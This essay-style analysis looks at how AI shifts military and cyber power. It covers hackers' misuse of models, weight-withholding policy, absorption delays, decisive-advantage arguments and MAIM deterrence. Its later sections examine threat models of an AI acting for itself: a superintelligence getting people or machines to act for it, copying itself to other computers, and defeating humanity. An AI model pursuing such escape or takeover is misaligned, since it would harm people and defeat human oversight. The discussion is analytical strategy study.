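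Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claimed that every class of actor its team investigated had adopted this way of working, from state services to lone individuals. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its software whenever security products detected it. A criminal group stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July, which supports part of Anthropic's account. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they are a poor guide to what a typical hacker gains.

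These hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's strongest models. A model that is well behind the frontier can evidently be good enough.

Even people in a country with excellent models may prefer a foreign one. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes two China-based actors, both apparently linked to the defence sector, who used Claude for work on naval defence and on attacking air defences. The article suggests that Claude was better or more convenient for the job. If so, comparing the best American and Chinese models would understate the AI capability available to these actors.

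### Iran's use of AI

Iran had fewer options because sanctions had limited its AI industry and the United States and Israel were bombing the country. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) covers January to June and concludes that AI very likely sped up what Iran was already doing, without giving it new abilities.

Propaganda benefited most from AI. A group whose customers include the Iranian government made videos mocking Donald Trump with Lego-style figures, and said AI let it finish a two-minute video in about 24 hours. Iranian diplomatic accounts also posted AI-generated memes and received nearly a billion views in 50 days. Views do not measure persuasion, and many viewers probably already opposed the war or disliked Trump. But making the material required few people and no advanced model.

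Iranian hackers used American chatbots for research, translation and programming. One group reportedly used ChatGPT when it attacked an American vehicle-tracking company in April, during the war. Much of the evidence comes from the hackers' code, which contains features, such as emojis, that human programmers rarely leave in. These features are good evidence that AI wrote parts of the code, but they do not show whether the attacks did more damage as a result. The security firm HarfangLab examined one campaign against Iranian human rights groups by hackers whose methods resembled those of a state-linked group. It found that AI had not made up for the hackers' haste and shallow technical understanding.

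Nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI in battle, although its officials have boasted of AI in drones and missiles. Recorded Future thinks Russian help makes it more likely that methods from the war in Ukraine contributed to Iran's drone attacks. Internet blackouts hid much of what happened inside Iran, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that it had no such weapons. Still, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz mainly with cheap weapons and geography. Propaganda gains from AI may have helped it outlast American patience, which would matter in Mack's theory of how weaker sides win, but there is no good measure of that effect.

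The Iranian government was the stronger side against its own citizens. It had bought surveillance technology from Russia and China, and Recorded Future thinks AI surveillance probably helped it crush the protests of January 2026.

### Does withholding a model keep it from an enemy?

A developer that wants to keep a powerful model from hostile states can refuse to publish its weights. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of when this works. The mathematical model is based on the fact that withholding weights delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A spy agency can steal weights, distil a model or use a foreign one, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have to wait.

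Each group has a rate, λ, at which it finds an adequate substitute, and the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. Without release, a group's chance of having a substitute after *t* years is:

chance = 1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. These are illustrative values, not measurements. He also considers opportunists, such as casual criminals, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute. After one year the figures are:

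| Group | Chance of having a substitute without release | Increase if the developer releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | About 0% | About 100 points |

Withholding gives attackers more time with the technology than defenders whenever the attackers' λ is higher. That alone does not make release the better choice. Release is better at a given date only if:

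benefit from defenders' gain > harm from skilled attackers' gain + harm from opportunists' gain + harm that nobody can undo later

Suppose a skilled attacker with the model does as much harm as a defender with it prevents, and none of the harm is irreversible. Release then gives defenders an advantage of only 11 points. Opportunists gain about 100 points, so release is worthwhile only if they would do less than about a ninth as much harm as skilled attackers with the same access. The case for withholding therefore depends mostly on casual misuse, although governments usually talk about rival states.

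A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This gives them a head start only if they deploy their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If deployment takes six months on average and the public release comes six months after defenders get access, Commey's rate for attackers implies about a 52% chance that defenders deploy in time. Doubling the wait before release raises the chance to 64%, and never releasing the model publicly raises it to only 68%, because attackers may still find a substitute first.

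Commey distinguishes having a model's weights from being able to use them. Using a very large model such as Kimi K3 takes powerful hardware, engineers and a way to fit the model into existing work, much as an army has to absorb a new technology before it can use it well. Suppose skilled attackers need one month to do this and defenders need a year. Six months after release, every skilled attacker would be using the model, compared with 38% if the developer had withheld it. Only 30% of defenders would have a usable substitute, the same share as without release. Defenders gain nothing from a copy they cannot yet run, so a release meant to equalise the two sides could favour the attackers for months.

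Commey compares four policies and finds that each is best for some parameter values, but he warns that the results depend strongly on the ranges he chose. His model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether to publish.

### Who gains more in cyber conflict?

Attackers can use AI tools to find flaws to exploit, and defenders can use the same tools to find flaws to fix. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asked how AI would affect each. He concluded that no single answer applies to all of cyber conflict.

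Defenders can design and monitor their own networks, and an attacker may have to get through several layers of protection. But attackers choose the target and the time, and may need to succeed only once. Defenders also need more reliable AI than attackers do. If an AI system guarding a hospital shuts down the wrong computer, patients may suffer, whereas a hacker whose AI makes a mistake can often try again. This is probably why unreliable models have been useful to attackers sooner than to many defenders. More reliable models would reduce that advantage.

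Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state agencies and individuals, and its cases partly support this. The campaign HarfangLab reported is evidence against it, because experts can spot model errors that novices often miss. Strong states also have more compute and earlier access to the best models, and they can afford staff to connect the tools to their other work.

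A weaker actor can gain a lot from AI and still fall further behind. For example, a small group might go from one successful break-in a month to five, while a state agency goes from 20 to 200. The agency's advantage would double, from 20 times as many break-ins as the group to 40 times, but the group's victims would still face five times as many break-ins as before. That ratio between the agency and the group matters more if the two are competing to steal the same secrets, but it hardly matters if the group wants to disrupt a water company.

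A stronger country also has more targets for others to attack. Lohn notes that because cyber conflict is cheap to enter, a less advanced nation may be able to threaten many digital targets in a more advanced one, and that small organisations cannot afford large teams of skilled defenders. A major bank with good AI may become safer while a small clinic that uses the same software becomes easier to attack. On present evidence, weaker actors gain most against targets like the clinic and least against opponents that can adopt the same tools just as quickly.

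## How large an AI lead would decide a conflict?

The best American models are six or seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A lead of that size would probably not decide a war today, because armed forces take years to put new models to use. But if AI speeds up research enough, a lead of a few months might decide one. Some writers think a single country, company or even AI system could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Whether they are right depends largely on how quickly ideas can become weapons, and on what a winner would need from the people it defeated.

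### Years to absorb a lead of months

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the American lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armies need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. That goes too far. If both sides need three years to absorb a model, the side with the better models stays ahead throughout. What matters is the difference between their absorption times:

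lead in the field = lead in models + rival's absorption time − own absorption time

Suppose one country's AI models are 6.5 months ahead of its rival's, and its forces take 36 months to put a new model into use. If the rival's forces also take 36 months, the leader keeps its 6.5-month lead in the field. If they take 24 months, the rival is 5.5 months ahead in the field, even though its latest models are worse. The 36- and 24-month figures are invented, and good public data on how long either country takes are hard to find.

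Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and "trusted operational use". To use AI in operations, an army needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules on who may authorise what, and links to older systems that weren't designed for them. The AI also has to keep working when the enemy cuts communications. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that can work when communications are cut, but the project is still at an early stage.

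Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as his example. He draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews, including some with members of the Ukrainian armed forces. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, AI already plays a growing part in intelligence analysis and decision support but may spread less easily in autonomous physical machines.

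Office software spreads much faster. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal AI platform gained 1.7 million active users in about six months, over 42% of the defence workforce. But those users had processed only about 11 million documents, or six or seven each. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January strategy also requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, but leaves how to do this for later. If the Pentagon could meet that deadline for drones and missiles as well as office software, absorption would hardly delay it.

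Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that America's technology is fine and that its problem is institutional. He thinks scarcity leads America's adversaries to build deadlier weapons than Western procurement does. Iran's cheap drones fit this argument. But scarcity also ruins armies, and those armies are easier to overlook than the few it has improved.

### Money and organisation

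Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Rich powers should therefore have the advantage when an innovation is expensive but suits existing habits, such as a faster version of a familiar warship. A cheap innovation that disrupts careers and routines may favour a smaller force, because it has less to reorganise.

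Horowitz tested his theory on suicide bombing, among other cases, because it costs little but demands a very different kind of organisation. He measured a terrorist group's rigidity by its age, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, argued that size was a better measure. If scholars can't agree on how to measure rigidity in terrorist groups, they will struggle even more with the American and Chinese armed forces. Analysts can use the theory to decide what to look for, but not to make a forecast.

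AI is also many innovations at once. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, which armies used in many ways. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects this breadth to limit the advantage of moving first in most areas. *Engines of Power* (2021) also predicts long delays, and notes that wireless telegraphy and searchlights required different organisational changes. A country might therefore adopt AI quickly for translation but slowly for submarines. *Engines of Power* emphasises industrial capacity and skilled labour, but concedes that technology adoption in general may be accelerating.

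### The argument from a 30-year lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts that AI may advance gradually, with many projects close together. He still puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with 400 more points wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. His argument has four main premises:

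- A great power that had got 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world.
- AI will make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and the lead needed will shrink in proportion, to between three years and 0.3 years.
- Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much, because they depend on people and institutions that stay much the same.
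- The leading project can live on investors' or government money for about five years, so it need not sell products that rivals could copy.

The conversion is simple:

lead in industrial-era years = actual lead in years × speed-up

A lead of 6.5 months would be worth 30 years only if progress were about 55 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo ends with a scenario in which a six-month lead is worth 15 to 150 years, which would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast. His own range of 10 to 100 times would make that lead worth five to 50 years.

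The historical premise is plausible for some weapons. Steam-powered ironclads made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade, and in a dogfight a modern fighter could probably shoot down 30-year-old aircraft until it ran out of ammunition. But the Germany of 1939 had the factories, fuel, trained crews and doctrine to use its designs. An AI project with 30 years' worth of new designs but only today's factories would be much weaker than the comparison suggests, at least until it had built some of what it had designed.

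Kokotajlo later imagined a conventional war in about 2040 to illustrate what a 20-year lead might look like. The advanced side would find targets and give orders much faster, its rifles would aim themselves, and for roughly the price of a tank it could send 1,000 drones at $10,000 each. He thought such a lead might let a small group take over the world, as the conquistadors took over Mexico and Peru, though he considered persuasion and politics a more likely route than war. Russia and Ukraine have since used huge numbers of small drones, many costing under $1,000 each, so drones were a good example. But the two countries copied each other quickly, and neither gained anything like a 20-year lead.

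### Would faster research widen the lead?

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how one project could pull ahead of the rest. Projects make discoveries and either publish or hoard them, and every project can use what the others publish. The project with the largest private hoard is ahead, even if the others together discover far more. If it also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the others add to theirs, its lead keeps growing.

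On these assumptions the lead grows slowly. If the leader hoards 12 discoveries a month, its rival hoards 10, and nobody publishes, then after 24 months the leader has 288 and the rival has 240. The leader reached 240 in month 20, so the lag is four months. At these rates, a three-year lag would take 18 years to develop. If other projects also publish 100 discoveries a month, both sides can use those, and the lag after two years is less than two weeks.

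Kokotajlo says that he left out an important effect, which is that discoveries in AI also speed up research. He expects this to make the gap grow much faster. It would certainly widen the level gap, but not necessarily the time lag. If the follower goes through the same stages at the same speeds as the leader did, it reaches each stage the same number of months later, however fast both are moving by then. What changes is how much those months are worth. If capability doubles at regular intervals, then:

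leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(time lag ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The lag grows only if the leader speeds up in a way the follower cannot repeat. A large advantage in compute might have this effect, because the leader could run many more AI researchers. Events since 2019 have most weakened the premise that the leader would not need to sell. American companies sell access to their models, and Chinese companies have apparently used that access to copy them, which shortens the lag. A company could stop selling its best model, but it would then have to find the money elsewhere.

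Research is also only part of making a weapon. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, four for research and six for testing, production and training. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast and changes nothing else, the weapon still takes just over six years. To make the whole process ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut those six years to less than one.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, could decide a conflict. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories and thousands of small decisions by people who have different goals and information they don't share. This is a good objection as long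 as people run the factories and the armed forces, but it would be weaker if machines did most of that work. Fearon himself thinks the largest military gains may go to whoever makes their defence industry radically more efficient.

### What the conquistadors had besides steel

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. In both cases a small force with better weapons brought down an empire of millions, which is why people who worry about AI use the conquistadors as an example.

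The Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities fought alongside Cortés because they hated Aztec rule. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor. Pizarro arrived as the Incas were finishing a civil war that had followed an emperor's death, probably in an epidemic. Spanish weapons were not enough to hold the Aztec capital in June 1520, when its people drove Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men.

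Portuguese fleets under Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and the island of Hormuz without help from disease. Their lead at sea let them take ports and tax trade, but they did not conquer Persia or the Indian interior, so the lead was decisive only for a narrow aim.

The role of local allies in Cortés's conquest partly supports the analogy. A country or an AI with a large lead could also recruit allies by paying them, persuading them or promising to defeat their enemies. Such a takeover would need divided opponents who saw the newcomer as useful, but not a 20-year lead in every kind of weapon. Cortés's allies found out too late how little say they would have after the conquest.

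### Conquest and occupation

In 1896 Britain defeated the Sultan of Zanzibar in about 45 minutes and installed its preferred successor. The United States had a large technological lead in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The leads were fairly similar in kind, but the stronger powers needed different things after the fighting.

A war can end with the loser destroyed, or with the loser's government giving in and making its own people obey, as Japan's did in 1945. Otherwise the winner has to govern, as the Americans tried to do in Iraq after dissolving its army in 2003. Better weapons greatly help a country destroy an enemy or frighten its government into surrender, but they help much less with governing, which takes policing, local knowledge and a lot of people. A common rule of thumb is one soldier or police officer for every 50 inhabitants, so a country of 40 million would need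 800,000.

Most empires have recruited soldiers and administrators from the people they conquered. In 1921 there was about one Briton in India for every 2,000 inhabitants, and Indians made up most of the army and the administration. Britain had armed and trained many of the soldiers it relied on, so superior rifles cannot explain why it stayed in control.

Vietnam and Afghanistan are weaker objections to Kokotajlo's argument than they seem, because the outmatched sides had powerful allies. The Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam with modern fighters and missiles, and the United States later gave Afghan rebels missiles to use against Soviet aircraft. If a country were 20 years ahead of everyone, nobody could give its enemies weapons as good as its own. But the Taliban outlasted the United States with sanctuary in Pakistan and no supplier of advanced aircraft or air defences, so powerful allies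 do not explain every case.

### A winner that does not need consent

Mack's theory of why big nations lose small wars depends on weaknesses that the stronger side in a future conflict might not have. It might not need the consent of the people it conquered. It might have no voters, taxpayers or conscripts at home to grow tired of the war. If it did not care how many people it killed, it would also have no limit on its aims. An insurgency could still inflict losses on such an enemy, but there would be no political will to wear down.

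A human government might get part of the way there. Fearon cites a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that political leaders or the heads of AI projects could create AI workforces loyal to them alone, perhaps with control of robot and drone armies. AI surveillance might also restore the local knowledge that Lyall and Wilson think armies lost when they mechanised. But a dictator still has generals, relatives and rivals who may object to a costly war, as Mack pointed out about closed regimes. The Soviet Union had no free elections and used enormous violence in Afghanistan, but it still withdrew.

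An AI acting for itself might have none of these weaknesses. In *We'd Lose*, a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose a fight with a superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. Their argument holds only if a program confined to a computer can get people or machines to act for it, physics allows much better weapons than today's, and the AI can develop them before anyone stops it. The AI would also have to want something that brings it into conflict with people, but that is a separate question from who would win.

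The premise that a superintelligence could act from inside a computer is the easiest to accept, because a program with an internet connection can already send messages, write software and pay for services. Better weapons are surely possible, since today's would have astonished an engineer in 1926. The assumed speed of development is the most doubtful premise, because a superintelligence might need experiments and would need factories, electricity and spare parts. As long as only people can run the power stations and chip plants, it has a reason to keep people alive and cooperative, which gives them something to bargain with, but that reason disappears once robots can do the work.

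Fearon argues that we can't usefully discuss policy if anyone may credit AI with any power that physics allows. He therefore starts with what a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss, or reliably forecast whether two countries will be at war in several years. These limits are real, but an enemy that can't predict the general's choice can still win by preparing for an attack from either direction.

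People might find a weakness in a superintelligence, as they did in the Go program KataGo. But a superintelligence at war would be unlikely to let them practise on an unchanging copy of itself or survive a failed attempt.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The monopoly was evidently not a decisive strategic advantage, at least in the hands of the government that had it.

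One reason is that the monopoly covered a single, scarce weapon. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, while the Soviet army was large enough to threaten Western Europe. American leaders also had little wish to start another war, and they expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. The case is therefore better evidence about a narrow lead held by a cautious democracy than about Kokotajlo's 30-year lead in everything. He also distinguishes being able to take over the world from choosing to do so.

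Kokotajlo uses the same period to support his premise about spying. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. However, the Soviets spent much of that time finding uranium and building reactors, which they had to do even with stolen documents. Someone who steals the parameters of an AI model has the finished model and needs only the chips to run it. Theft could therefore close a lead in AI much faster than it closed the lead in atomic bombs.

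### A lead over a nuclear-armed rival

A lead in other technology matters much less once both sides have nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, but Fearon argues that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by either. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may bid higher even if it is weaker.

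To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one it launched. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden weapons and the leader has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the leader would need a 99.99% chance against each one.

A cyberattack that disabled the whole command system would not have to succeed 100 separate times. Fearon replies that the defender can keep its critical systems off any outside network, and that such an attack would only gain the attacker time. The defender could also add decoys, hide submarines in large lakes or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge.

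If he is right, no lead now measurable in months would let the United States or China conquer the other. A modest lead could still decide a smaller conflict. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear deterrence also assumes an opponent with cities to lose, so it is much less clear what would deter a superintelligence, especially one that could copy itself to other computers before an attack.

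### Would rivals strike first?

A decisive lead would take time to build, and rivals might act before it was complete. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state came close to building a superintelligence it could use to dominate its rivals, they would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the world is already close to this situation, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable.

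Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence would work only if each state believed that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival would attack any attempt to build it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. He doubts that governments would be so sure. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than an AI that is about to become superintelligent.

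AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that spying on rival AI projects and preparing attacks on data centres are routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands. It also assumes that Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. That may be true, but a government can ignore alert analysts, as Israel's did before October 2023.

Mowshowitz also questions what a few months of delay would achieve. If a rival were six months behind, two attacks that each delayed the leader by three months would remove the lead. A rival three years behind would have to repeat the attack many times while the leader improved its defences. Sabotage is therefore most useful while the lead is still small, which is also when the evidence that the lead will become decisive is weakest.

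If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this would be dangerously unstable. A government might also attack over a lead that did not exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, right or wrong. American officials believed for years in a missile gap that did not exist, and a policy of striking first would have made that mistake far more dangerous.

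In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore treat the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as itself a danger. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets to AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. These policies make sense if a country could survive a rival's lead, but if Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky and Soares are right, resilience might only delay defeat.

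### Premises that evidence can test now

Absorption is the easiest to measure. The Pentagon could record when a company releases a model, when the first combat unit has it, and when most units do. It could then run exercises to test whether those units fight better with it against an opponent who jams their radios and hides. Public figures on the number of accounts don't show how quickly combat units get a model or whether it helps them fight, and outsiders may never see the results of the exercises.

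Evidence on the speed of progress is already accumulating. If research became ten times as fast, scores on Epoch AI's index should eventually rise much more steeply than now. The time it takes to turn a new design into a weapon in service matters just as much for Kokotajlo's argument. If models improve much faster but ships and missiles take as long as before, a lead of a few months in AI will not become a lead of decades on the battlefield. The new American defences against distillation will also test his premise about copying.

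We can't run a comparable test of whether a superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody could resist, because nobody has a superintelligence. War games can explore whether governments would bomb a rival's data centres, but the players know that no one will bomb theirs in return. A leader who thought an AI lead had become decisive would also be unable to test that belief realistically beforehand. Fearon points out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a nuclear power under real conditions, so the attacker would have to trust a simulation.
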